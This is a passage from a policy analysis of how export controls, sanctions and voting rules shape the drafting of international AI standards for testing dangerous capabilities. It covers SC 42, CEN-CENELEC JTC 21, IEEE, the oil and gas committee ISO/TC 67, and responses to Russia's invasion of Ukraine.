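Suppose an American company has put its method for testing cyber capabilities on its website, where anyone can download and copy it. Published information is outside the EAR, with narrow exceptions such as some encryption software. So the company's engineer can present the method to any group, open or closed, even with companies on the Entity List present, without relying on the July 2024 exemption.

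Much the same applies to the simplest version of part (a), because it contains little or no technology. Evaluators can also use the standard once it is published. BIS confirmed that the exemption can cover a certification firm that applies a published standard it did not help write.

**An unpublished method, shared in an open group that intends to publish its standard.** The engineer now proposes basing a technical annex on a method her company has not released. Her company has to classify the method first. A general procedure for choosing tasks, running a model several times and scoring the results would probably be EAR99. It would then pass the first check, and the group's intention to publish the standard would satisfy the second.

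If the method turns out to be more sensitive, the exemption does not apply, but the company may still be able to share the method at an open meeting. Information that a speaker gives without restriction at a meeting open to the interested public counts as published and is excluded from the controls. IEEE relied on this exclusion in 2019. A closed SC 42 working group would not qualify for it. The company should also be sure that it wants to publish the method, because listeners at an open meeting may take notes.

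A serious test of dangerous cyber or biological capabilities may include confidential tasks close to real attacks or laboratory work, with answers that show how to complete them. The Commerce Control List covers technology connected with certain pathogens and toxins, and with software for breaking into computers. This technology is controlled for reasons beyond anti-terrorism, so it fails the first check for the exemption. The engineer may then need a licence to share it even with colleagues from countries friendly to the United States, whether or not a listed company is present. Some military material comes under the State Department's arms-export rules instead, which the exemption does not affect.

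Some confidential test items are less sensitive. A question based on a textbook may contain only published information, and a bare score may not count as technology. A company should therefore classify items individually or in small groups, rather than the test as a whole. If a classification is unclear, the company can ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence. Either may take longer than a committee will wait, and when BIS revised Huawei's entries in 2020, the stated licensing policy for them was a presumption of denial.

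### When a safety test has to stay secret

The exemption favours published standards and low-level technology. This suits a wireless protocol, which is more useful when everyone can read it. But a test of dangerous capabilities often has to stay secret, because its contents may help an attacker and because developers may train their models on published questions, deliberately or not, so that the scores no longer mean much.

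Harmless questions kept secret only to protect the scores can pass the July 2024 test, because participants may keep working papers confidential as long as they intend to publish the standard. Hazardous material fails the first check, however good the reason for sharing it. Putting questions in a restricted annex could also cause trouble, because that part of the standard would never be published. BIS's explanation of the 2024 rule doesn't discuss such an annex, and the wording is unclear on this point.

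Open meetings don't solve this problem. A company showing test items to an IEEE working group might reasonably ask people not to take notes. The meeting would then no longer be open under IEEE's definition, and employees of listed companies would have to leave.

The practical answer is probably to publish the procedure and leave the hazardous items with a few evaluators. The standard could specify what kinds of capability a test must cover, who may run it and how to report the result. That may be enough for part (a), but part (b) is harder because its threshold depends on how difficult the hidden items are. Delegates from Brazil or China would have to accept a limit based on a test they could not inspect, and they might suspect that the item writers had chosen a difficulty that suited American developers.

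American export law is only part of the reason. A responsible laboratory would refuse to circulate hazardous biological test items to a committee of several dozen countries even if no government forbade it, and other governments have their own export controls. Moving the work from New York to Geneva would leave these limits in place. American law makes a clearer difference with sensitive material that fails the first check but that its owner would willingly show to trusted colleagues abroad. For example, two evaluators may need a licence before they can compare the detailed results they need to recommend a threshold.

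## Checking sanctions before admitting participants

Sanctions prohibit dealings with particular people, organizations or countries, even when nothing sensitive changes hands, whereas export controls depend on what a participant shares as well as who receives it. A standards body could breach sanctions by refunding a sanctioned delegate's travel costs, even if the working group discussed only a published test method that export controls allow participants to share. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs American sanctions. The EU, the United Kingdom and Switzerland have their own, so members of the same group may have to consult different lists.

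### The check, in order

Anyone who admits participants to a group, or sends an expert to one, can work through four questions:

1. Is the person or the employer on a sanctions list? Americans must freeze the property of anyone on OFAC's main list and generally may not deal with them. The same restrictions generally apply to an organization if listed persons together own at least half of it, even if its own name is not on the list.
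2. Is the country under embargo? Americans may have almost no dealings with Iran, Cuba, North Korea or certain Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine, according to Gibson Dunn's *International Trade 2025 Year-End Update* (2026), a law firm's annual review. The United States has narrower sanctions on Russia itself, and in 2025 it lifted its general sanctions on Syria.
3. Does an exemption cover the work? US law exempts most trade in information and publications from sanctions, and OFAC has applied similar reasoning to the drafting of standards.
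4. Is money or a service involved? Fees, travel grants, sales of standards and certification may fall outside an exemption for drafting.

Suppose Russia's standards body nominates an engineer to the SC 42 group working on part (a) of the example requirement. She is not on any sanctions list, but a bank on OFAC's list owns 60% of the company she works for, so the restrictions on the bank also apply to the company. American members would need legal advice on whether they can rely on the exemption for drafting, because OFAC's main answers to standards bodies concern embargoed countries, not listed companies. They certainly shouldn't pay her employer to carry out a trial evaluation.

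A participant's sanctions status can change during a project. In 2025 OFAC added nearly a thousand people, organizations, ships and aircraft with links to Iran to its list, and the United States removed more than 500 Syria-related parties. EU and UK sanctions on Iran returned that September. Export controls have been a greater risk to AI developers than sanctions, and Gibson Dunn discuss AI in that context in their review. But a large developer could still come under sanctions through its owners.

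### IEEE and its members in Iran

In the summer of 2001, a bank flagged a transaction between IEEE and an institution in Iran. IEEE began negotiating with the U.S. Treasury over whether the embargo rules applied to it. In the meantime, its leaders decided to comply, reasoning that IEEE had to obey the law of the country where it is headquartered (*U.S. Treasury Department Issues Free Press Ruling*, IEEE Spectrum, 2004).

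In January 2002 IEEE withdrew services from members in embargoed countries. According to Miller's *IEEE restores services*, these members could no longer use IEEE email addresses, gain senior membership, renew their memberships online or organize student chapters. IEEE also restricted the editing of papers by authors in those countries, which at the time were Cuba, Iran, Libya and Sudan.

More than 5,100 people, most of them IEEE members, signed a petition against the restrictions. Some members complained that IEEE had hidden the measures from them and had not asked other scientific organizations for help. Miller's *IEEE members furious* reports that they also blamed IEEE for seeking, on its own, a federal ruling that stopped all American societies from publishing nearly all papers by Iranian authors. Many of IEEE's members in Iran, who numbered about 1,700, quit.

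Other American organizations, such as the American Institute of Physics and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*, took a different view of the law and refused to comply with OFAC's rules. IEEE's base in New York exposed it to the embargo, but its restrictions also reflected its choice to be more cautious than its peers. It had more reason for caution than a publisher, since it provided accounts and other services to members in the embargoed countries.

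OFAC reversed its position on publishing in April 2004, after Howard Berman, the congressman who wrote the exemption for informational materials, told the agency it was contradicting his law. IEEE could again review, edit and publish papers from embargoed countries, but some limits on membership services remained. IEEE restored most services that October. Years later, Iranian students were still running unofficial IEEE branches without money or formal recognition, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013).

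The 2004 ruling covered publishing but did not settle the status of standards work. IEEE wrote to OFAC in July 2004 and again in January 2005, and OFAC replied that May. In *Case No. IA-6489* (2005), OFAC accepted that members of a working group collaborate to produce a written document, so their work came under its general licence for publishing, which nobody has to apply for. OFAC's *Cuban Assets Control Regulations, Sudanese Sanctions Regulations, and Iranian Transactions Regulations* explains that the agency had created such licences for Cuba, Sudan and Iran because some publishing activities would otherwise have been prohibited as trade in services.

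This reasoning would apply well to a group drafting either part of the example requirement, because a standard is a written document. It is less helpful for the group's activities other than writing.

### The oil and gas committee

Despite the 2005 answer, some participants in ISO committees, especially in oil and gas, began to worry in 2011 that they were violating US sanctions. Iran became a participating member of ISO/TC 67, the oil and gas committee, in 2012. Some participants then withdrew from technical work, and progress on about 200 standards stopped, according to IOGP, the international association of oil and gas producers.

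OFAC told ANSI in August 2012 that Americans could take part in ISO and IEC work, even though standards bodies in embargoed countries helped write the standards and later adopted them. When the American Petroleum Institute asked for clarification, OFAC's reply, *Case No. MUL-2012-298212-1* (2014), appeared to weaken the earlier guidance, and ANSI asked again in 2015. OFAC answered separately for each embargoed country between 2016 and 2018. ANSI's *OFAC Issues Further Confirmation of Its 2012 Guidance on US Participation* (2016) reports that the answer for Iran confirmed that developing international standards did not violate the sanctions. For North Korea, OFAC issued a licence.

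The industry already had a workaround for the problem. Under an arrangement that began in June 2012, ISO gives IOGP the latest published version of a standard, and experts revise it on IOGP's platform. Once the draft is final and public, IOGP submits it to ISO, where all member countries can review it and vote. The programme has produced more than 100 standards.

IOGP still considers the arrangement vital, although OFAC has confirmed that ordinary ISO work is lawful. Companies may see little benefit in relying on that assurance when a mistake could bring a heavy penalty. ISO also told individuals and their employers to decide for themselves whether to take part, even though it had concluded, after taking legal advice, that its process complied with US and EU sanctions.

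SC 42 could face the same difficulty if American AI companies became nervous about another member. A committee can manage without most individual delegates, but it would struggle to set the threshold in part (b) if the companies with the most capable models stayed away.

### Four responses to the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested all these arrangements. ISO's secretary-general told members on 8 March that ISO and its Russian member had agreed to postpone technical meetings under Russian leadership (Mujica (2022), in *Message from the ISO Secretary-General*). Russia's national committee in IEC also agreed to suspend the committee work it led. Neither organization expelled Russia or told other members to avoid Russian experts.

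Some members wanted ISO and IEC to do more, and Standards Australia encouraged them to take stronger action (Nestor 2022, *Standards Australia condemns Russian invasion of Ukraine*). At the International Telecommunication Union, a treaty body, the United States and the EU worked together to keep Russians from leading sub-committees (Newman 2022, *US, EU prevent Russians from heading ITU sub-committees on international standards*). Governments could do this through diplomacy, without a sanctions rule barring Russians from the meetings.

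On 22 March Mujica (2022) wrote again, saying that members had to assess the sanctions at national or regional level. He passed on ANSI's view that Americans could continue to work with Russian participants if the process stayed open and nobody shared proprietary or controlled information. He also reported that EU officials had said informally that ISO meetings counted as "multilateral or regional meetings", which Europeans could attend with Russians present. The European Commission had not yet given a final answer.

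DIN (2022), Germany's national standards body, repeated the Commission's initial feedback but said it could not give a legal assessment. It also stopped selling and licensing standards to Russia because of the European sanctions. DIN's members could therefore attend an ISO meeting with a Russian expert, but DIN could not sell that expert the finished standard.

CEN and CENELEC went much further than ISO. In a vote held on 2 and 3 March, their presidential committee unanimously agreed to suspend cooperation with the Russian and Belarusian standards bodies. They accepted that suspending the Belarusian body would cost each association €22,360 from its 2022 budget (CEN and CENELEC, 2022). Staff removed access for all experts from the two bodies and asked committees to exclude any who were taking part informally. CEN and CENELEC also suspended a regional organization to which Russia and Belarus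 belonged, although experts from other members, such as Armenia and Kazakhstan, could continue under their own agreements.

The notice to committees described these steps as in line with EU measures against Russia. But the Commission initially thought Europeans could still attend ISO meetings with Russians, so EU sanctions probably didn't require a complete break in technical contact. CEN and CENELEC seem to have made a political choice, which was easier for them than for ISO because the Russian body was an outside partner with no membership to revoke. Ukraine's body became an affiliate of both associations in January 2023, along with those of Georgia and Moldova (CEN and CENELEC (2022)).

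### What Swiss law required of ISO and IEC

Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia on 28 February 2022 and put them into an ordinance dated 4 March, according to the trade association Swiss Medtech's guide *Sanctions against Russia*. The measures include freezing assets, which the Swiss Federal Council's *Ordinance on measures related to the situation in Ukraine* (2022) defines as preventing any action that would allow the assets to be managed or used, apart from normal administration by financial institutions. A payment to or from a listed person could therefore cause ISO more trouble than that person's comment on a draft.

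Switzerland has since followed the EU in extending the measures. Mondaq's *Swiss sanctions against Russia* reports that it widened its bans on services in May 2025. Baker McKenzie's *Switzerland implements remainder of EU's 19th sanctions package against Russia* says a later package restricted commercial payment services for Russian nationals and residents. These restrictions could make it harder to collect a fee from a participant in Moscow, even where attending a meeting is lawful.

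Swiss authorities don't check participants on ISO's behalf. In *Interpretation of articles of UKRO* (2026), the Swiss economic affairs secretariat (SECO) places sole responsibility for compliance on the people and organizations concerned. It also says that Switzerland tries to apply its sanctions as the EU does, which helps explain why informal word from Brussels was useful to ISO in Geneva. Mujica discussed American and EU law in his letter of 22 March, but not Swiss law.

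### Russia's place in SC 42

Russia still takes part in JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee. Russian delegates attended its meeting in Chengdu in November 2025, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists Russia among the participating members at its May 2026 meeting in São Paulo, where ANSI supplied the committee manager.

Russia also appears to remain involved in SC 42. In 2026 ISO/TC 154, an ISO committee on electronic commerce, appointed two people to represent it in SC 42, after the Korean and Russian standards bodies nominated candidates. Russia has also continued to use SC 42's work. An Austrian expert edited the subcommittee's standard on the transparency of AI systems, ISO/IEC 12792. That text became the basis of a Russian national standard that took effect on 1 May 2026, according to the Institute of the Information Society's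 *National standard GOST R 72515-2026, prepared by Volgograd State University and IIS* (2026).

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) names more than 20 project editors, none of them Russian, and the subcommittee's working groups had no Russian leaders either. Sanctions may not be the reason, because ISO/IEC JTC 1 also lists no Russians among the editors SC 42 reappointed in October 2020, more than a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia was active in the subcommittee without holding these posts, and had offered to host a plenary in 2021, which the pandemic moved online.

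### Who has to screen participants

How much screening a standards body must do depends largely on whether it deals with individuals directly. IEEE has members who pay fees and receive services, so it must screen them itself. In SC 42, much of the screening falls to the national bodies that choose the experts and to the experts' employers.

| Body | Who does most of the screening? | Who bears the legal risk? | What excessive caution looks like |
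|---|---|---|---|
| **SC 42** | National bodies and employers | Participants and employers under their own laws; ANSI under US law; ISO and IEC under Swiss law | Companies keep their experts at home, as they did in oil and gas |
| **CEN-CENELEC JTC 21** | National bodies and the associations' Brussels staff | Those organizations and the participants, under EU or national law | Staff remove all experts from a country, whether or not they are on a list |
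| **IEEE** | IEEE | IEEE and its American participants | IEEE withdraws lawful services from all members in a country, as it did in 2002 |
| **NIST consortium** | NIST, before it offers an agreement | NIST and the consortium's American members | NIST rejects foreign applicants whom it could lawfully admit |

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic protocols, did not react as IEEE did, although the company that administers it must comply with OFAC's rules. When contributors asked about sanctions, IETF (2021) replied that most of its activity was speech, which the rules or the US constitution protected, and that it knew of no case in which OFAC's rules had kept anyone from taking part. It said that if such a case arose, it would try to avoid the prohibited transaction while keeping the person in the discussion, apply for a licence, or even challenge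 the restriction legally.

The comparison is a little unfair to IEEE, because the IETF was writing 16 years after OFAC accepted that drafting standards was a form of publishing, and it had an interest in reassuring its contributors. Still, the IETF's approach is sensible for a group handling the example requirement. The group can refuse a payment or withhold a service without excluding the person from the drafting.

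IEEE later took a similar approach with Huawei, but that case concerned export controls and doesn't settle what sanctions allow.

### When an evaluator sells a service

Writing part (a) is publishing, but an outside evaluator usually runs the test as a paid service. The July 2024 exemption from export controls can cover that service, but OFAC's exemption depends on producing a written document, so an evaluator can't safely assume it covers a commercial test.

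In 2022, ANSI advised that Americans could keep drafting standards with Russians, but its accreditation arm, ANAB (2022), which approves firms that inspect and certify others, told those firms to halt all accredited activity in Russia and Belarus. That May, the European Commission's *Recommendation to the EA in the context of the situation in Ukraine* (2022) restated that accreditation and assessment bodies in the EU had to comply with sanctions.

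A Russian or Iranian developer might therefore be unable to hire an American or European evaluator, even if its government had voted for part (a). If SC 42 accepted only evaluators with Western accreditation, some willing developers could not comply. SC 42 could instead accept competent evaluators from any country. More countries could then use the rule, but the committee would need a way to judge evaluators whom many of its members could not visit or pay.

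### Effects on the text of standards

Sanctions have changed who attended meetings, who led committees and where experts wrote their drafts. None of the accounts of IEEE's dispute, the oil and gas committee or the response to the war identifies a specific requirement that a standards body changed or dropped because of sanctions. SC 42's October 2024 resolutions record objections by the United States, the United Kingdom and others to proposed projects, including one on assessing the reliability of AI systems, but no dispute about sanctions.

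The oil and gas case comes closest. Work on about 200 standards stopped, and companies had to keep using the older versions in the meantime. IOGP's arrangement also let the experts on its platform shape each text first, while other ISO members had to wait for a finished draft. Those members could still ask for changes and vote against the draft, but clauses are harder to rewrite at that stage. This probably affected some wording, though IOGP gives no example.

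The same mechanism could affect the example requirement without anyone intending it. If American developers drafted part (b) in a separate group to avoid a sanctioned participant, they could settle the proposed threshold before most of SC 42 saw it. Russia's presence in SC 42 has not led to such a split so far. Sanctions on a leading Chinese developer would make one much harder to avoid, because China has led one of the subcommittee's working groups and supplies several of its editors.

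## Counting members and votes

The experts who write a standard usually don't decide whether to publish it. In SC 42 and CEN-CENELEC, national standards bodies vote on the experts' text, while at IEEE individual engineers or companies vote. NIST's consortium has no comparable ballot, because the agency decides what to release. Someone who wants the example requirement adopted has to estimate support among both the drafters and the voters, who may be different people.

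### Who votes in SC 42

A national standards body can join an ISO committee as a participating or an observing member. Participating members must vote on every question formally put to the committee and contribute to its meetings. Observing members receive the documents and may comment and attend. ANSI explains in its procedures that joining a parent committee does not bring membership of its subcommittees, so JTC 1's 47 participating members had to decide separately about joining SC 42. Several dozen countries participate in the subcommittee, and each has one vote. Luxembourg's vote would count as much as that of the United States toward the threshold in part (b).

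Every ISO member, including those outside the committee, may vote in the last two ballots. The first is on the enquiry draft, which goes out once the committee has settled its text, and the second is on the final draft. A country that sent nobody to the working group can still help to approve or block part (a).

A new edition of the ISO/IEC Directives came into force on 5 October 2026 (ISO, 2026). It is the first single set of procedures for both organizations, and it drops the separate supplement for JTC 1 (ISO/IEC, 2026). A 2026 briefing from the Japanese Standards Association (JSA) confirms that the two-thirds and one-quarter tests still apply. The two-thirds test counts only participating members' votes, while the one-quarter test counts all votes. Under a long-standing rule in the Directives, a vote against without technical reasons is excluded, as an abstention is, so a government that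 dislikes part (b) has to find a technical objection to it for its vote to count.

ISO also changed the count for joint working groups in 2026. Previously, only the participating members of the lead committee counted towards the two-thirds. ISO now combines the members of all the committees involved, counting each country once. The change could affect part (a), because SC 42 shares its testing group with SC 7, the JTC 1 subcommittee for software engineering. That group is already writing a specification on red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it. If the new policy covers JTC 1's subcommittees, countries that have never joined SC 42 could help decide a testing standard.

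### One ballot under ISO and IEEE rules

Suppose 30 participating members of SC 42 vote on the example requirement, 21 for and 9 against, and no other country votes. Support is 70%, above the two-thirds required, but 30% of the votes are against, over the limit of a quarter, so the draft fails.

When only participating members vote, the limit on opposition is the stricter test, because a draft that meets it has at least 75% support. ISO (2026) uses this shortcut in its monthly update, which says a draft needs approval from at least 75% of the members voting. The shortcut no longer holds when other countries vote. If 9 of 30 participating members opposed a draft, ten supporting votes from countries outside the committee would reduce the opposition from 30% to 22.5%, and the draft would pass. Outside votes can also defeat a draft. One with 24 participating members for and 6 against would fail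 if five other countries voted no, since 11 of 35 votes is 31%.

Abstentions can also help the draft pass. If two of the nine opponents abstain, the count is 21 to 7. Exactly a quarter of the votes are then against, which ISO allows. Persuading two reluctant countries to abstain therefore has the same effect here as winning their votes, and is probably easier.

The 21 supporters might still be able to publish the draft as a technical specification, which has lower standing than an International Standard. The previous edition of the Directives let a committee do this when it could not get a draft through the final ballot, provided two-thirds of its voting participants agreed, and the supporters make up 70 per cent. A regulator or customer could still refer to the specification, though opponents could point out that it had failed as a full standard.

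IEEE forms a separate balloting group for each draft. In some projects the voters are individuals, and several may work for the same company. In others they are organizations with one vote each. IEEE sorts voters into categories of interest, such as producers and users, and requires a balance so that no category dominates. For a draft to pass, at least 75% of the group must return a ballot, fewer than 30% of the returned ballots may be abstentions, and 75% of the votes for or against must be in favour.

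Thirty ballots from a group of 40 would just meet the return requirement, but 70% support is below IEEE's approval threshold. The working group could still answer the objections, revise the draft and send it out again, and voters could then change their votes. The draft would pass if two of the nine who voted against it switched or abstained.

In SC 42, the nine opponents are national bodies, each of which has to agree on a position within its own country. In a small IEEE ballot of individuals, several of the nine might work for the same large company, within the limits of the balance rule. A developer that opposed part (b), or a safety organization trying to stop a weak version of part (a), would therefore find it easier to collect negative votes at IEEE.

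### How population counts in CEN and CENELEC

CEN and CENELEC each have 34 national members. Twenty-seven represent EU countries, and two represent Iceland and Norway, which are in the European Economic Area (EEA) but not the EU. The other five represent the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Türkiye, Serbia and North Macedonia. A company, whether German or American, can send experts through a national body but has no vote of its own.

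Votes on a European standard depend on population, according to *How we work* by CEN/TC 278, the committee for intelligent transport systems. Under recent editions of the rules, a draft needs support from 55% of the members that vote, and those supporters must represent 65% of the voting countries' population. EU governments use the same two percentages when they vote on most laws.

A draft can therefore pass or fail on a vote of 21 to 9, depending on which countries oppose it. Suppose the British, Swiss, Turkish and Serbian bodies abstain and the other 30 vote. If the nine opponents are the smallest of these countries, from Iceland to Lithuania, they represent about 13 million people, or 3% of the total, and the draft passes. If the nine are Germany, France, Italy and the six smallest countries, they represent about 217 million people, or 47%. The draft then fails because the 21 countries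 that support it represent only 53% of the population.

For the example requirement, this makes the German and French bodies much more important than they are in SC 42. France and Germany are also home to several of Europe's larger AI developers and industrial users. If twenty small countries were persuaded to support part (b), it would be doing well in Geneva but could still be far from passing in Brussels.

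### A second count for standards the Commission requests

Regulation 2022/2480, the 2022 amendment to the EU's standardisation regulation, adds another count when the European Commission has requested a standard. The national bodies of EU and EEA countries decide whether to accept the request, whether to start the projects it needs, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards.

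CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* puts this into practice through "double counting". Staff count the votes of all members, then count those of the EU and EEA bodies ("Blue-type Members") alone. If the EU and EEA bodies approve a draft, it passes even if the full membership rejects it. If they reject a draft that the full membership supports, it becomes "pending". The technical committee has two weeks to discuss it before it goes to the Technical Board, which oversees the standards programme. If the board can't reach consensus, its EU and EEA members decide by weighted vote.

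If Germany, France and the Netherlands oppose a requested standard on outside testing and the other 31 members support it, supporters represent about 73% of the population in the full count, and the draft passes. Without the five non-EEA countries, the share falls to about 63%, mainly because the count excludes the United Kingdom and Turkey, which together have more than 150 million people. The law of the host jurisdiction thus changes the result from passed to pending, and the EU and EEA bodies decide what happens to the draft.

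The Commission said the change was meant to prevent undue influence from outside the EU and EEA over standards in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity. The change was aimed mainly at the telecoms body ETSI, where companies vote directly and some multinationals had more votes than national bodies did. Companies had no votes in CEN and CENELEC, where the Regulation mainly took the final say away from five national bodies, including the British one, which has many experts in AI standards.

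American objections to the European system predate the Regulation. For years, the US Trade Representative has complained in its annual reports on trade barriers that American producers must meet European standards without a fair say in writing them. Reserving the decisions for EU and EEA bodies adds to that grievance, because a company may supply expertise and money but have no part in approving the result. Some critics also think Europeans have too much say overall. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels regulatory assertiveness collides with standards development process diplomacy* reports a view among national experts that Europeans get "two bites at the cherry", since their national bodies vote in both the global and European committees.

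The complaint about exclusion is stronger for ETSI than for JTC 21. The Regulation restricts only decisions, so American companies can still take part in drafting through their European subsidiaries and lobby the national bodies about their votes. A British evaluator is in a more awkward position, because her national body can send her to write part (a) but can't outvote the EU and EEA bodies if the Commission has requested the standard.

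The Commission has made no such request for general-purpose models, so CEN and CENELEC would currently treat the example requirement as ordinary work and count all 34 members together. If the Commission later made a request, the second count would apply. The requirement could then gain legal effect in the EU, but British, Swiss and Turkish support would no longer help the proposer.

| Ballot | Who votes | What approval takes | Result of 21 for, 9 against |
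|---|---|---|---|
| **SC 42** | National bodies, one vote each | Two-thirds of voting participants for; no more than a quarter of all votes against | Fails, unless votes from outside the committee dilute the opposition |
| **CEN-CENELEC, ordinary work** | 34 national bodies | 55% of voting members, with 65% of the population | Depends on which countries are against |
| **CEN-CENELEC, requested by the Commission** | 34 national bodies, but the 29 from the EU and EEA prevail | The same test, applied again to the EU and EEA bodies | Depends on which EU and EEA countries are against |
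| **IEEE** | Individuals or organizations in a balloting group | 75% of the votes for or against | Fails, but the group can revise the draft and try again |

### How a minority can use consensus

Most disputes end before a ballot, because committees look for consensus first. Consensus under CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* requires that there be no sustained opposition on substantial issues and that the group has tried to reconcile the arguments. A major industry or a large national delegation might be able to prevent consensus, but one stubborn expert can't.

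The definition leaves the leader of the group to judge whether an objection is substantial, whether the people making it are important enough, and whether they have persisted. A minority that wants to stop part (b) can improve its chances on all three points by stating its objection in technical terms (for instance, that two laboratories measure the same model's biological capabilities differently), finding other delegations to repeat it, and raising it again after each revision. The majority may eventually give way to keep to the schedule, particularly if the opponents also have enough votes to defeat the draft later.

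The European committee's work on risk management gives an idea of how long this takes. By November 2025 the working group had dealt with requests to reconsider the definitions and general requirements but was still going through requests about the risk management process, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes for the committee. The same group had agreed unanimously on the quality management draft in October. It is hard to judge from outside whether the requests improved the risk management text or merely delayed it.

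Delay also has more ordinary causes. Adam Leon Smith attributes part of it to the size and diversity of JTC 21, and part to the AI Act requiring standards in areas with no established practice to write down. According to slides in the Council of the EU's files, many experts were also new to drafting standards. Standards for dangerous-capability testing would probably have all these problems, along with a smaller pool of people who know how to do the testing.

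### The decision to skip a vote

On 30 September 2025, the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC postponed the registration of new projects not directly linked to the Commission's request, in order to speed up the AI standards. The pause was to last until the requested standards had been through public enquiry and the working group responsible had resolved the comments. Anyone proposing the example requirement to JTC 21 that October would have had to wait because work on the Commission's request took priority, although the Commission had not vetoed other work.

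At their meeting of 14–16 October, the boards also asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups of experts who were already active, to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would see these drafts "for information and final comments" before public enquiry. If the enquiry vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish a draft without the usual formal vote. The aim was to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

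CEN-CENELEC relied partly on existing rules that allow a shorter procedure, and kept the enquiry open to all national members. Its treatment of comments was more unusual. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, if the formal vote is skipped, JTC 21 will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. A national body that broadly likes a draft but wants one clause changed would normally approve it with a comment. Without the formal vote, that comment would come too late for the first edition, so the body would have to vote against the whole draft to press for the change.

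Bertuzzi (2025), in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, reported that the experts on the committee strongly opposed the decision and that some thought it broke the organizations' own rules. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reported drafters' warnings that the process was likely to seriously harm standardisation. Supporters of the decision argued that the public enquiry preserved transparency and that companies urgently needed the standards. The chair of JTC 21 then drew up an implementation plan meant to take the experts' concerns into account.

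The critics' concern about who would control the text was reasonable, because a small group can settle the structure and wording of a long draft before most members see it, leaving the rest to argue for changes against a deadline. But the procedure did not give companies a vote, and national bodies could still reject a draft at enquiry. In its voting policy, CEN-CENELEC also advises committees not to skip the formal vote if the enquiry result is pending, which protects against publishing a text that EU and EEA bodies have rejected.

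The six fast-tracked drafts dealt mainly with trustworthiness, datasets and bias. None had been published by the end of July 2026, when CEN-CENELEC presented EN 18286, which was not one of the six, as the first standard in support of the AI Act. The working group for EN 18286 had already agreed on the text, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) gives 30 October 2025 as the start of the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the formal approval stage closed on 11 June 2026, but not whether members voted a second time.

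The first standard to arrive, on quality management, had unanimous support in its working group. That fits the experts' view that agreement saves time, but the subject was also more familiar than bias or robustness, and the draft had a head start. The emergency measures didn't produce standards by the AI Act's original date of August 2026, and EU legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

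### Who sits in the European AI committee

If companies decide what standards contain wherever the body is based, they should be prominent among the drafters in Brussels, even though companies can't vote there. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, reported that more than half of the JTC 21 members it identified worked for companies or consultancies. The committee doesn't publish its experts' employers, so the group had to work them out from other sources.

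In a reply to the European Ombudsman, however, the European Commission cited an internal survey that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent to the experts in March 2025. According to the Commission, the results showed that civil society organizations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a self-employed consultant could count as corporate in the campaign group's study and as independent in the questionnaire. The consultant's clients would matter more than either label, and the complaint asked for consultants to disclose their clients. The questionnaire also relied on experts' descriptions of themselves, and those who cared about inclusiveness may have been more likely to answer. Neither count measures how many hours people spend on a draft or whose wording stays in the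 final text.

Companies have an advantage in European standard-setting because they can pay staff to attend meetings for years. Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw argue that well-resourced firms can shape standards to suit their commercial interests, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. For politically disputed digital standards, they would prefer the European Commission to oversee the process and issue specifications itself. In its reply, the Commission defends a central role for industry, arguing that the work needs technical experts and that companies are the main users of the standards.

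EU money offsets some of the imbalance. On average, the Commission provides about €1.37 million a year to the consumer group ANEC and €366,000 to the trade unions' confederation for all their standards work, of which AI is only a part. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies and receives €1.65 million, leads the JTC 21 working group on quality and risk management. Large firms can easily spend more than that, but the subsidies bring in people who might otherwise not take part, and Switzerland provides no comparable support for SC 42.

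Corporate Europe Observatory took its concerns to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the committee's minutes and working documents. The Commission answered that it didn't hold information on affiliations, because CEN and CENELEC's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. A code of conduct also bars participants from revealing outside the meetings who said what without consent. The Commission argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, since a harmonised standard has legal effect only after the Official Journal cites it.

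In April 2026 the Ombudswoman wrote that important issues remained, including whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). On 25 November she closed the case without finding maladministration. In her view, the Commission reviews the standards' substance before approving them and is working to bring in more civil society groups (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She also made suggestions for increasing transparency.

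Her decision concerned the Commission's conduct, so it doesn't clear companies of dominating the committee. It also leaves outsiders dependent on rough estimates. Someone proposing part (a) in JTC 21 would have to find out from the members or a national body how many of its opponents work for the same few developers.

Firmer evidence shows that companies don't always prevail in Brussels. The Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 against the AI Act's article on quality management and decided that the standard's concept of risk differed too much from the Act's. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, and the committee's experts know that the Commission can later refuse to cite their work. That gives the host influence over wording even when most of the drafters come from industry.

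### American and Chinese roles in SC 42

SC 42's Swiss host has nothing like the Commission's role, so the committee offers a different test of whether running a committee gives a country power over it. Americans run SC 42 but held three of the 17 positions on a November 2024 list of officers published by ISO/IEC JTC 1: the chair, the committee manager and the leadership of the working group on data. Japan also had three, Ireland and the United Kingdom two each, and China one.

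China was more prominent earlier. Its experts held five of the 17 former posts on the same list, including the secretariat of the group on use cases, while experts from the United States held one. China still leads the working group on computational methods. The former posts cover several years, and some were in short-lived study groups, so the figures don't establish a steady decline.

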